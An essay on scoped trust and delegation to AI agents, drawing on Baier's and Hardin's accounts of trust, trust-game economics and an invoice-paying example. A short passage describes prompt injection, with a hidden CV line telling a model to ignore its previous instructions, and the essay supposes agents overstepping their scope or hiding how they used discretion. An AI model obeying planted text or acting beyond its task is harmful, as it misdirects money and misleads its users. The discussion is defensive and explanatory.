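# Scoped Trust and the Delegation of Tasks to AI Agents

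## What trusting an agent with a task involves

Scoped trust is trust that covers a particular task or thing. A patient may trust a dentist with a tooth and have no view on whether the dentist could fill in a tax return. Most everyday trust works like this, though someone who says "I trust her" leaves out what they trust her with and why.

Moral philosophers and computer security engineers have both dealt with this subject, mostly separately. Philosophers wrote little about trust until Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complained of a "strange silence" in their tradition and asked whom one should trust, in what way, and why. Security engineers had to decide how much authority a program should have to do its job. Both concerns apply to AI agents, which are programs that can do tasks using people's money, files or correspondence. Anyone who delegates a task to an agent has to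 decide how much to entrust to it, and on what evidence.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason for its behaviour. For example, people rely on a bus to keep to its timetable and on a chair to hold them up (University of St Andrews, *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*). Relying on something does not require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, held that it is enough to plan around the supposition that the thing will happen. A commuter who leaves the house at eight to catch the bus is relying on it, even if she suspects it may be late.

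Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, and they usually illustrate the difference with cases where things go wrong. If an alarm clock fails, its owner may be late and annoyed, but would not say that the clock had betrayed them. They might say that of a friend who promised to telephone at seven and did not bother. People can also rely on a person without trusting him. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock, and Baier points out that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

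Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. It may depend on the other party's goodwill, interests or commitments, and it is not obvious that an AI agent has any of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's 1996 claim that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". By an agent she meant something with a will, so her claim leaves open whether today's AI agents qualify.

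Researchers who study how people use AI distinguish trust from reliance differently than philosophers do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust in that field as a user's attitude towards a system, and reliance as what the user does, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. Someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Both distinctions therefore allow for reliance without trust. "Reliance" is the safer word for what a person does in handing a task to an AI agent, since it applies whether or not the agent could betray anyone.

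### From "A trusts B" to "A trusts B with X"

You might trust your neighbour to water a plant while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish trust as a two-place relation between two parties ("A trusts B") from trust as a three-place relation that includes the task ("A trusts B to water the plant"). It traces the distinction to H. J. N. Horsburgh in 1960.

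Philosophers fill the third place in the trust relation in different ways. Russell Hardin put an action there (A trusts B to do X), Baier put a valued thing (A trusts B with C), and others put a whole domain of dealings. Most treat the three-place form as basic, though a few hold that trust in a person is more basic.

Naming the task is useful in practice because it makes room for a neutral state. In *Trust and Distrust*, Jason D'Cruz (2020) writes that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues when it comes to financial planning. He has no grounds for either attitude, and his lack of trust is not a criticism of them. Similarly, someone can let an AI agent pay bills but keep it away from the savings account without thinking anything is wrong with the agent.

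For delegating work, though, three places are too few. A fuller form is this:

**A relies on B for task X, within limits L, on ground R.**

A is the truster and B the trustee. The limits L cover how B may do the task, for how long and with what resources. The task and its limits together make up the scope of the reliance. The ground R is A's reason for expecting B to do the task. B will usually have some discretion within the scope, meaning choices that A has left to B. For example, a bookkeeper told to pay a stack of bills by Friday can choose the order of payment but not who gets the money.

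Limits and grounds must be specified along with the parties and the task, because two arrangements can involve the same parties and the same task and still call for very different evidence. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch, a small correction to a program, which an AI agent writes to fix a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code, and the developer will probably catch any problem. If the agent puts the identical patch into the program without review, the main concern becomes how severe a failure could be, since nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the program breaks in use. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it hardly needs them, because a sensible person would want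 to know more before agreeing to the second arrangement, even though the patch is the same.

### Why the ground limits the scope

A ground is a reason to expect B to do a particular thing, and it supports trusting B only with tasks to which that reason applies. Suppose an agent has a good record of paying invoices. That work means matching a supplier, an amount and an account number to a document and sending the money on time, while choosing investments means weighing risk against return and judging how soon the money will be needed. The agent's record is a reason to give it more invoices, but someone who also lets it choose investments is relying on it for that task with almost no ground.

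Suppose the agent has paid 300 invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be only about one in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05), so the rate is probably lower. But the calculation assumes that the next case resembles the previous 300. An investment plainly doesn't, and an invoice with an unfamiliar bank account may not either, if none of the 300 had that feature. The agent's record can therefore be a poor guide to some cases even within a single task.

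How widely a judgement of someone's trustworthiness applies also depends on which quality is being judged. D'Cruz gives the example of a person who does both electrical work and plumbing. Doubts about their competence at electrical work may not extend to their plumbing, although they tend to if the person seems not to know the limits of their own skill. Doubts about whether the person cares what happens to you extend much further. Presumably, evidence of good character, if one had it, would likewise support trust in a wider range of tasks than a good record at one task would.

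People do not reliably keep their confidence inside these bounds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants use one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's outputs were scripted to fix its accuracy on each task in advance. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the system's output or acted independently. They carried their beliefs about the system from one task to the next. For every 10 points of accuracy they credited to it at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but about half as fast as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their decisions to accept the system's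 output depended mainly on these beliefs.

Some of this carry-over may be reasonable. The system was the same throughout, and a person might sensibly guess that its abilities on different tasks were related, so the researchers' benchmark of a complete reset between tasks looks strict. The slow correction is more worrying for anyone delegating a long job. Participants in the experiment made one decision at a time and could learn as they went, but a person who hands over a whole batch of work may learn nothing until it is finished.

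A more capable model can perform worse in use if users misjudge what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes a case with two models. Users can tell that the weaker one handles only basic arithmetic, so that is all they give it. The stronger one does better on every question, but users misjudge where its strengths lie and give it questions that it gets wrong. Its average error in use is therefore higher than the weaker model's.

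### Agents, permissions and planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that uses tools such as an email account, a folder of documents or a payment system. It takes a series of actions to complete a task with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also open the supplier's invoice, enter the amount in the accounts and send the money.

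*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, defines delegation to include transferring authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries, as well as dividing up the work. Either party may be a person or an AI agent. The paper also sorts tasks by how easily someone can check the result and how easily someone can undo it. A draft email can be discarded, but a financial trade or a deleted database is hard to undo, and the paper calls for stricter safeguards for such tasks. Paying a bill is closer to the trade than to the draft.

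A permission is a setting in the software around the agent that allows or blocks an action. It differs from an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. An agent told to pay only the suppliers on a list will probably comply, but if the bank's system refuses transfers to any other account, the agent cannot pay anyone else, whatever it has read or concluded. Permission is also separate from ability. A model may be able to write an order for shares without having permission to place it.

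The gap between instructions and permissions matters because of prompt injection, where someone places text in material an AI agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. Programmers learned to close a similar weakness in database software by keeping commands apart from data. A language model has no such division. It takes in the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what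 a misled system can do.

### The charity's invoices

Suppose a charity's treasurer asks an AI agent to pay 40 supplier invoices totalling £18,000. This paying agent can send money from the charity's bank account. It asks a second agent, the reading agent, to open each invoice and report the supplier, the amount and the bank details. On one invoice, the bank details differ from those the charity has used for that supplier before.

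The supplier may have changed banks, a fraudster may have forged the invoice, or the reading agent may have misread a digit. The document may also contain hidden text that led the reading agent to report a different account from the one printed on the page. In each case, the paying agent receives the same kind of line, with a name, a sum and an account number. The average invoice is £450, so the loss might be modest, but money sent to the wrong account can be hard to recover, and the charity would still owe the supplier.

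There are two relations of reliance here, and the form separates them.

| | Treasurer and paying agent | Paying agent and reading agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truster (A) | Treasurer | Paying agent |
| Trustee (B) | Paying agent | Reading agent |
| Task (X) | Pay the 40 invoices | Report the supplier, amount and bank details on each invoice |
| Limits (L) | These invoices only, £18,000 in all | These documents only, no power to pay |
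| Ground (R) | A good record of paying ordinary invoices | Not yet settled |

The treasurer also relies indirectly on the reading agent, perhaps without knowing it exists. Pranav V and colleagues describe the same situation in software, where one agent designs a program and another writes the code. A developer who approved the design and never rereads it line by line still depends on the designing agent through the code.

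The case leaves two practical questions. The first is how the treasurer should oversee the paying agent: which payments to approve beforehand, what to check afterwards, and when to withdraw its authority. Approval alone may achieve little if the treasurer sees only a summary built from the reading agent's report, because the summary would contain the same wrong account number. The second is on what terms the paying agent should rely on the reading agent, and in particular whether a reported change of bank details should ever be enough to send money to a new account.

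## Baier's view that trust leaves something in another's care

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier started with the motive a truster counts on, which she took to be goodwill. She then asked what the truster leaves within the other person's reach, and arrived at the form "A trusts B with valued thing C". Later philosophers have argued mostly about the goodwill, but her account of what the truster leaves in another's care is more useful to someone delegating a task.

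### Goodwill and vulnerability

On Baier's view, only reliance on another person's goodwill is trust. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying food there, but anxiously. They may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits, but they no longer trust the people around them to mean them no harm. Blackmailers and comedians also rely on how other people will react, without necessarily trusting them. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's greed and also trust him to want no one hurt, at least while that wish costs him nothing.

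Anyone who depends on another person's goodwill is vulnerable if it runs out, so Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The truster gives someone an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they won't take it. Baier thought this was reasonable only if the truster had good grounds for that confidence, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The weaker standard is enough for a tourist asking a stranger for directions, but it would be rash to rely on it when handing over a bank account.

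Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denied that she had meant "accepted" to imply a decision. Babies trust their parents before they can decide anything, and adults often do not realize they trusted someone until that person lets them down. Adults also cannot trust on request. Someone who hears "Trust me!" either already trusts the speaker or will want a reason.

### Why care needs discretion

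People accept this exposure because they can't look after everything they value on their own. Raising children and staying healthy both take help, and some goods, such as conversation and chamber music, don't exist without other people. Baier argues that anyone well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it. A nurse who can adjust a patient's drip can also stop it. A person who kept everything out of others' reach would be safer from them but would lose their help.

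This led Baier to model trust on entrusting, following John Locke. Besides asking whom A trusts, one can ask what thing, C, A has put in B's power. She admitted that one sometimes has to strain to find a C. She defined trust more fully as letting others take care of something the truster cares about, where doing so involves some discretion.

C is a thing of value, and someone can do what they agreed to do without looking after it. For example, a babysitter may stay until midnight, as agreed, but ignore a child who has a fever.

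A reader for *Ethics*, the journal that published the paper, suggested that a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter in the mailbox on the corner leaves the child no discretion. Baier replied that the child might find the mailbox sealed, since the authorities in Washington sealed mailboxes on Inauguration Day for security. It would then be sensible to bring the letter home, and wrong to leave it on the ledge or wander across town looking for another box. The child would have to decide this without instructions from the parent, who probably never thought of it.

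The reply shows that any task may call for discretion, but not that every trustee needs much of it. The parent could have added, "If anything goes wrong, bring it back." The child would then only have to notice that something had gone wrong. Even that takes some judgement, because the parent can't list everything that would count as going wrong.

People also leave choices to a trustee because they lack expertise. A householder with a blocked drain doesn't list the methods the plumber may use. If she knew enough to make the list, Baier says, she would be a competent plumber herself. Contracts face both problems, since they can cover only events the parties have imagined, and the parties must know enough to describe what they want.

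In her 1991 Tanner lectures, *Trust*, Baier treats refusing to use discretion as a failing in itself. One example is a man who remembers a relative's birthday by having his bank send the same flowers every year. Another is a university administration that responds to every budget shortfall by cutting all departments equally. Both are predictable, but they have stopped thinking about what the relative would like or what the university needs. Baier says trustworthiness is more than the dependability of "a well-programmed robot".

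This is persuasive about friends and university presidents, but less so about routine work. A treasurer who wants 40 bills paid might be very happy with the well-programmed robot, as long as none of the bills is unusual.

### Where the care stops

In Baier's best-known example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well, and the parents might like the colour, but he has been untrustworthy as a babysitter because nobody put the decoration of the house in his care. Besides goodwill, a trustee needs to recognise where the job ends, and Baier thought normal people can pick this up from cues.

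In Baier's example of a friend, someone who describes her troubles trusts the friend to listen, fairly sympathetically, and to keep them private. If the friend goes off to confront the person causing the trouble, she has interfered, because the speaker told her about her affairs but did not ask her to manage them. The friend still has some discretion over how to respond and, unless she has sworn absolute secrecy, when to tell someone else.

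The library case shows how much depends on describing C correctly. You walk into a lonely part of the stacks, look round at the few people there and judge them harmless. You are trusting them with more than leaving you alone, because if a pile of books began to topple and one of these people shoved you out of the way, you would be grateful, even if the shove hurt. Suppose instead that a stranger seizes you from behind, frightens you badly and explains that she did it for your own good, to teach you to be more careful. Even if she is sincere, and right that you are careless, you would still object. Baier's explanation is that you trusted her with your peace and safety here and now, and she took charge of your long-term safety instead.

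Baier's description gets both strangers right, while the obvious simpler ones each get one wrong. If we trusted strangers to leave us alone, the rescuer would have broken that trust, and if we trusted them to do whatever is good for our safety, the one who grabbed you would be excused. But Baier may have worked out what C was only after seeing which stranger we resent, since nobody in a library announces what they are trusting the other readers with. This weakens her explanation of trust between strangers, though it is less of a problem for someone delegating work, who can say beforehand what the trustee is to look after.

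### Harm that passes for honest judgement

A bookkeeper who may choose the order in which he pays bills could always pay his brother's firm first and make a small supplier wait until the last day. Every payment would arrive by the deadline, and his employer allows any order, so nothing in the records would look wrong. If asked, he could say that he used his judgement, as his employer told him to.

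Baier thought that trust brings a special vulnerability to harm that the truster has not yet noticed, or to disguised ill will. When an operation goes badly, the surgeon may have been unlucky, careless or malicious, and the patient often can't tell which. A surgeon who passes off carelessness as bad luck keeps the patient's trust and so can do more harm. Baier concluded that when we trust people to use their discretion without malice, we also trust them not to mislead us about how they used it.

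The truster can't remove this danger by removing all discretion, since the trustee needs some to be useful. Wider discretion also makes it harder to say when the trustee has failed. Baier therefore held that trusters need tact and some willingness to forgive a choice that turned out badly, because otherwise few trustees will put up with them for long. She also saw the risk that the fault a truster tactfully overlooks may be a well-hidden abuse.

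In her Tanner lectures, Baier described trust as a willingness to delay the accounting. The truster lets someone get on with a matter and waits to see how it turned out. The truster can still make checks, and people usually check some of the matters they leave to someone but not others. Baier thought a surprise visit to a babysitter would be offensive, but that it would be sensible to arrange a phone call during the evening with a new one. A builder may refuse to finish the job if the client stands over her and queries every move. Baier had no rule for how often to check, and said that the hard questions were about "the timing of the audits".

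An AI agent presumably won't quit because its user checks on it too often, so one of Baier's reasons for limiting checks may not apply to it. Another of her reasons still applies, because checking takes time, and a user who checks everything may as well do the work themselves.

### Unequal power

Baier complained that moral philosophers, when they discussed trust at all, had concentrated on people who make agreements. Contracts suit adults of roughly equal power who don't know each other well. Each side states what it will do, and either can claim damages if the other fails to do it. Because this keeps the risks low, Baier called trust between contracting parties a limit case of trust. Contracts are a poor model of trust between a baby and its parents, because the baby can neither agree to terms nor enforce them. They also didn't suit the many women whose property and work became their husbands'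 on marriage, which left them with little to promise.

Baier's longest example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. His trust is sensible if he thinks she wants much the same for the children as he does, even when he doesn't understand or approve of everything she does. If he comes to suspect that some of her aims conflict with his, he may still be safe in relying on her, because she would lose her home and children if he caught her working against him. But Baier says that if he decides only fear holds her to her duties, he should reduce her discretion to almost nothing. Otherwise she could use it as cover to defeat his purposes, or to gain enough power that his threats no longer worried her. As long as he leaves her any discretion, he has to trust her to some extent.

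The argument applies beyond marriage. A penalty deters someone from doing what the truster would recognise as a breach, but the choices left to their discretion don't look like breaches. Threats can therefore replace trust only where the truster can see and judge what the other party is doing.

### Whether trust survives being understood

The husband's arrangement may be prudent and still be rotten. Baier proposed a separate test of moral decency, under which trust is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. If the wife learned that her husband was counting on her fear, or on her failure to notice that he exploited her, ordinary pride would lead her to look for a way out. If he learned that she was counting on charming him into forgiveness, he would become harder to charm. A doctor who learns that a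 patient is counting on her professional pride has no such reason to change.

Baier saw several problems with the test. It assumes that people have enough self-respect to resent exploitation, so a thoroughly servile person's trust might pass. It considers each pair of people separately, although each person's trust depends on many others, and it hardly applies to strangers who meet once in a library. Applying the test can also damage a healthy relationship, which may not survive a long inspection of both parties' motives.

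By the time of the Tanner lectures, Baier had largely given it up because it was unusable and assumed that people understand human motives better than they do. She turned instead to how positions are designed. The United States Constitution limits a president to two terms and gives Congress powers of its own, which does some good whatever the president's motives are. Baier thought trust was still necessary under such arrangements, because someone has to watch the officials, and adding another layer of inspectors raises the question of whether the inspectors can be trusted.

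### The confidence trickster

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an objection from Richard Holton as one reason to doubt that relying on someone's goodwill is sufficient for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but he doesn't trust her. Holton looked for the difference between trust and mere reliance in the stance that a truster takes towards the other person.

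Baier's move from goodwill to entrusting doesn't obviously help with the trickster case. The trickster cares about his scheme and his victim could ruin it, so he too has left something he values in her power.

The best reply is in Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, which uses the example of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff. Suppose Madoff tells an investor that he has nearly all the capital for a deal and needs her help with the rest. He believes, correctly, that she will want to help because he is counting on her. If she refuses, he may be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Cogley argues that this is because a truster believes the other person owes them goodwill, as friends owe it to each other. Madoff is only pretending to be a friend, and he knows she owes him no such goodwill.

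This preserves Baier's idea that trust concerns goodwill, and it explains why a breach of trust feels like betrayal, but it also narrows what counts as trust. Cogley suggests that a customer whose dry cleaner tears her shirt would feel angry and disappointed but not betrayed, so she may not have trusted the cleaner in the full sense. It is less clear how to classify the strangers in Baier's library, whom she counted as trusted, because they have almost no relationship with the person walking past.

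"Goodwill" is also hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones once held a view close to Baier's but came to think that it faced a dilemma. If goodwill means friendly feeling, we often trust people without expecting it. But if it includes conscientiousness and every other decent motive, expecting goodwill means little more than expecting the trustee to have some positive motive.

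Someone delegating a task can leave part of this dispute open, because people can entrust something to a person without trusting them. Cogley describes a wife who decides not to monitor a husband who has been unfaithful. She may believe that he will now be faithful, or she may doubt it but judge that constant monitoring would harm her and the children more than taking the risk. She partly entrusts the marriage to him in both cases, but she trusts him only in the first.

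### What Baier would ask the treasurer

Baier allowed for artificial trustees, such as firms and nations. These act through people, who can have good or ill will toward others, so her remark doesn't settle whether software can have good or ill will. Her questions about care and discretion are still worth putting to the charity's treasurer, who has asked an agent to pay 40 invoices.

The instruction "Pay these invoices" specifies an action, but not what is left in the agent's care. The treasurer values at least two things that depend on that action, the charity's money and its good standing with suppliers. Paying most of the invoices serves both. When an invoice has unfamiliar bank details, though, an agent looking after prompt payment has a reason to send the money, while one looking after the charity's funds has a reason to wait. An experienced bookkeeper would probably know which mattered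 more. The treasurer shouldn't assume that the agent will pick up the same cues, and can tell it that protecting the money comes first.

The agent could reasonably choose the order of the charity's payments, but it should not decide that a supplier has changed banks. If an invoice lists an unfamiliar account, the agent should bring it back to the treasurer rather than pay it or search the internet for another account number. The agent may say that the charity pays too much for electricity, but if it switches supplier, it oversteps like Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery without being asked.

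The treasurer also needs to know how the agent used its discretion. A summary that reads "40 invoices paid" would look the same whether the agent had queried the new account or accepted it without checking. A list of the invoices on which the agent had to make a choice, with the original documents attached, would be more useful. The treasurer could also take that choice away from the agent with a permission set at the bank.

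## Hardin's view that trust rests on the other party's interests

Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought that a customer has reason to trust a shopkeeper if she knows he wants to keep her as a customer, whether or not he also wishes her well. He considered this the most common kind of reason for trusting anyone. Baier, by contrast, thought that customers who count only on a shopkeeper's wish for profit don't trust him.

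### An interest in the truster's interests

On Hardin's account, which he called encapsulated interest, I trust you on some matter because I think it is in your own interest to attend to my interests in it. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he explained that you have this interest because you want our relationship to continue. In his words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". I can trust you while knowing that you might let me down, as long as I think you have a strong interest in not doing so.

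For Hardin, trusting someone requires thinking that they take your interests into account, so interests that happen to coincide are not enough. Suppose your neighbour clears the snow from a shared drive every morning because she has to get her own car out. You can rely on her, but your needs play no part in her decision, and she won't clear the snow if she takes a week off work. Now suppose that you feed her cat when she travels and she would like you to keep doing it. She then has a reason to clear the drive for you even when she doesn't need it herself. Hardin made a similar point about Kant's neighbours, as Faulkner (2017) reports in *The Problem of Trust*. To trust Kant to walk past on time, they would have had to think that he had their interests at heart when he decided to take his walk.

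The interest need not be commercial. Karen Cook, in *Trust in Society*, describes two ways one person can come to encapsulate another's interests. A mother may identify so closely with her child that the child's welfare is among the things she most wants. More often, the trustee wants the relationship to last. Hardin's account leaves out someone who helps purely because it is right, though Cook suggests that many apparent cases of this are, on closer examination, nearer to encapsulated interest.

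Hardin defined trust less strictly in a 2005 book with Cook and Margaret Levi than he had in 2002. They wrote that trust exists when one party believes the other has an incentive to act in her interest "or to take his or her interests to heart". Woodruff (2008), who quotes this in a review of the book, asks whether incentives can really lead someone to take another's interests to heart. The first half of the definition also seems too broad. A neighbour who clears the snow for her own car has an incentive to act in your interest, so the 2005 wording seems to count her as someone you trust. The 2002 wording excludes her because it requires her to value the relationship.

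Coercion also gives people strong incentives, but Hardin did not think it produced trust. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, says that when someone does our bidding at gunpoint, the risk of default is so small that it would be pointless to speak of trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, likewise explains that the person holding the gun is too certain of the other's interests for trust to matter.

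This is not quite convincing. A woman may be just as certain that her mother will look after her baby, and it would be odd to say that her certainty prevented her from trusting her mother. Hardin's own definition explains the case better. The man at gunpoint doesn't value the relationship and wants it to end as soon as possible. He attends to the gunman's wishes only while the gun is pointing at him, and is probably looking for a chance to grab it. The wife in Baier's example who stays loyal out of fear is in much the same position.

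### Why Hardin treated trust as a belief

Hardin held that trust always takes the three-place form, so "A trusts B" is short for a list of things that A trusts B to do. Encapsulated interest helps to explain why the list is limited. A friend's wish to keep the friendship may be a good enough reason to feed a cat for a week, but not to lose a month's sleep caring for a baby.

Hardin also thought that trust was a belief about the other person, which the truster cannot adopt at will. I can decide to lend you £50, but I need some evidence about you to believe that you will repay it. Baier had made a similar point, that adults cannot trust on request.

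This is why Hardin resisted the idea that trusting is entrusting. Leaving something in another person's hands is an action, and he classed such actions as decisions about whether to take a risk. The wife in Cogley's example stops monitoring her husband despite her doubts, so she takes the action without having the belief. A man may also have the belief without taking the action, if he is certain that his sister would look after his savings but never asks her to. If trust were entrusting, he would not trust her, although he plainly does.

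Baier could answer that she was describing what trust puts at stake, and that she too required confidence in the trustee. Hardin's separation still helps anyone delegating work to ask whether they have given a trustee more than their opinion of it supports. But it gives little guidance on how a trustee should use its discretion, which Baier discussed at length.

Karen Frost-Arnold (2008) argues that trust doesn't require belief, because a truster may merely accept, as a premise in her plans, that the other person will do what she expects. Hardin would presumably say that a truster who merely accepts this is taking a risk. Frost-Arnold also thinks that trust can rest on the trustee's sense of duty, which Hardin's account doesn't cover.

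Hardin complained that many theories of trust were really theories of trustworthiness. They describe what makes a person reliable, such as good character or moral commitment, with little about what the truster knows. He also noticed that if trustworthiness were a matter of character, then whenever you trusted someone and I distrusted him, one of us would have to be mistaken. On his own account, we could both be right. For example, a builder who expects ten more jobs from you and none from me has a reason to work carefully on your roof that he doesn't have for mine.

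Because trust depends on what the truster knows, two people can also reasonably differ about the same trustee. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argued that people have to judge others using whatever knowledge they have, and that early experience may affect their capacity to trust for a long time. Someone who was often cheated as a child may avoid taking chances on people, and so miss dealings that would have benefited both sides and have fewer opportunities to find out that he was wrong. Cook describes experiments by Toshio Yamagishi that fit this picture. People who trusted readily were better than distrustful people at telling which partners would cheat, which suggests that they were not merely gullible.

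### The repeated trust game

Economists study these questions with an experiment called the trust game. In the version Faulkner uses, the truster has £100 and can keep it or send some or all of it to the trustee. Whatever she sends is multiplied by four. If she sends all of it, the trustee has £400 and can return as much as he likes. If he returns half, each ends up with £200.

If they play only once and the trustee cares only about money, he will keep the £400. The truster can work this out, so she keeps her £100, and both are worse off than they could have been. If she isn't sure what kind of person he is, and cares only about her average winnings, she should send the money only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that he will return half. Otherwise her expected return is less than £100.

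Repetition gives the trustee a reason to be fair. Suppose that the truster sends £100 every round as long as he returns half, and stops forever if he doesn't. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value to the trustee today of £1 in the next round. It is less than 1 because people usually prefer money sooner, and because the next round might never happen. If he keeps faith, his income is worth

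200 + 200d + 200d² + … = 200/(1 − d).

If he cheats, he gets £400 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore at least as good when 200/(1 − d) ≥ 400, which requires a discount factor d of at least 0.5. If d is 0.9, honesty is worth £2,000, compared with £400 for cheating. If d is 0.4, honesty is worth only £333, so cheating earns him more.

The result depends on how much the truster asks for. If the trustee has to return a share r of the £400, he keeps 400(1 − r) each round, and the same calculation shows that honesty pays when d ≥ r. A truster who asks for £120 of the £400 could therefore rely on a trustee with a discount factor of 0.3, but might not be able to rely on a less patient one.

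Charness and colleagues (2011) summarise the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, as follows: infinite repetition can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough. They think this may describe small societies fairly closely, where people deal with each other often and know who everyone is, but that the system is likely to break down in larger ones.

The game also suggests a limit on how much to trust someone with at once. A trustee with a discount factor of 0.9 who usually receives £100 a round values the rounds after this one at £1,800 today. If the truster suddenly sends £1,000, it becomes £4,000, and he gains £2,000 by keeping the half he should return, which is more than the relationship is worth to him. She can safely send at most £900 in a single round. Hardin made the same point when he asked to whom you would sell your house in exchange for a legally unenforceable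 promise of monthly payments for twenty years. Even someone who has repaid a hundred small loans might be a bad choice.

Now suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, the trustee has no future dealings to protect, so he keeps everything. The truster expects this and sends nothing. But then he has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth round, so she sends nothing in that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never starts. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

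People don't usually reason this far ahead, and the argument works only if each player is confident that the other will. It also requires a definite last round. If the players only know that each round has some chance of being the last, d already includes that chance, and cooperation can survive. Still, a client has good reason to check the final invoice from a contractor who is about to retire.

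### Trust between strangers

Faulkner objects that encapsulated interest can't explain trust in one-off dealings. For example, people follow directions from strangers in cities they will never visit again. These strangers have no relationship with them to preserve, so they lack the kind of interest Hardin describes.

The objection is strongest when the truster could end up worse off if the other person lets her down, the two will not meet again, and she knows nothing about the other person's motives except that people generally prefer more money to less. Sending the £100 then looks irrational. Yet Faulkner, drawing on work published in 2000 by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, reports that people who play the trust game once, with a partner they know nothing about, mostly cooperate and think that the trustee ought to cooperate in return. He notes that the result has some qualifications.

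In an earlier experiment, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995) gave 32 people $10 each, let them send any of it to an anonymous stranger, and tripled whatever they sent. The senders gave $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, a slight loss. But the recipients could have kept all the money anonymously, and many returned some of it.

Hardin can explain the senders' behaviour fairly easily. On his account, sending money to a stranger is taking a risk, and people take risks for many reasons without believing that the other person has an interest in repaying them. The money that recipients returned is harder to explain, since they had no future dealings to protect. In *Internet Capital*, he notes that people tend to generalise from behaviour that serves their interests to a sense that it is right. Someone who has spent years returning favours to colleagues may therefore return a stranger's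 money in a laboratory. Hardin also accepts that moral commitment and good character can be grounds for trust in some dealings, although he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common.

That seems a reasonable position, but it makes encapsulated interest one ground for trust among several. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, list Hardin among the writers who see trust as "calculative", meaning that people trust because they expect the other party to be trustworthy. They describe this as the dominant view but note that other researchers had recently challenged it.

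The truster could remove the problem by changing the situation, for example by insisting on a contract or promising further business. The philosopher David Gauthier says that this misses the point, because it doesn't show why cooperation would be rational without such devices. He argues that it is rational to be the kind of person who cooperates with others of the same kind. Others will avoid people who take every advantage they can, so those people lose more in missed opportunities than they gain by cheating.

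Faulkner replies that this works only if cooperators can recognise each other or have reason to think that most people are cooperators, and cheats have an incentive to look honest. He compares the truster to a blue jay deciding whether to eat a brightly coloured butterfly. Monarchs are bad for the bird, but viceroys, which look very similar, are good to eat. If there are enough viceroys, the colours are a poor guide, and the bird can't work out how many there are without knowing something about the local butterflies. Similarly, a truster who reasonably expects strangers to cooperate must already know something about her society, so she is not as ignorant as the problem supposes.

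Someone with a job to delegate may reasonably overlook Gauthier's point. She can ask for a contract, so she doesn't have to show that cooperation would be rational without one.

### The wish for a good opinion

Philip Pettit proposed a reason for relying on strangers that doesn't depend on future dealings with them or knowledge of their character. People want others to think well of them. When a truster hands over her £100, she shows the trustee, and anyone watching, that she thinks he is trustworthy. He can keep that good opinion by returning the money and will lose it if he doesn't. Her trust therefore gives him a new reason to be reliable, so she may have a reason to rely on him even if she had no reason beforehand to think him trustworthy.

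The argument is clever and describes a familiar situation. A customer who says "I'll leave it to you" may well get better work than one who says he will check everything. Faulkner accepts that the argument identifies a reason people can have for relying on others, but he doesn't think it solves the problem of the one-off game.

Pettit says only that the trustee is *likely* to want the truster's good opinion, while a solution would need every trustee to want it. Even a trustee who does want it also wants other things. In Faulkner's game, returning half costs him £200, so the truster's good opinion has to be worth at least that much to him. A neighbour's might be, but this is less plausible for a stranger who will never learn his name. The truster, who by assumption knows nothing about his motives, can't tell which desire is stronger. If she has grounds for thinking that he cares more about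 his reputation than about £200, she is no longer ignorant of his motives.

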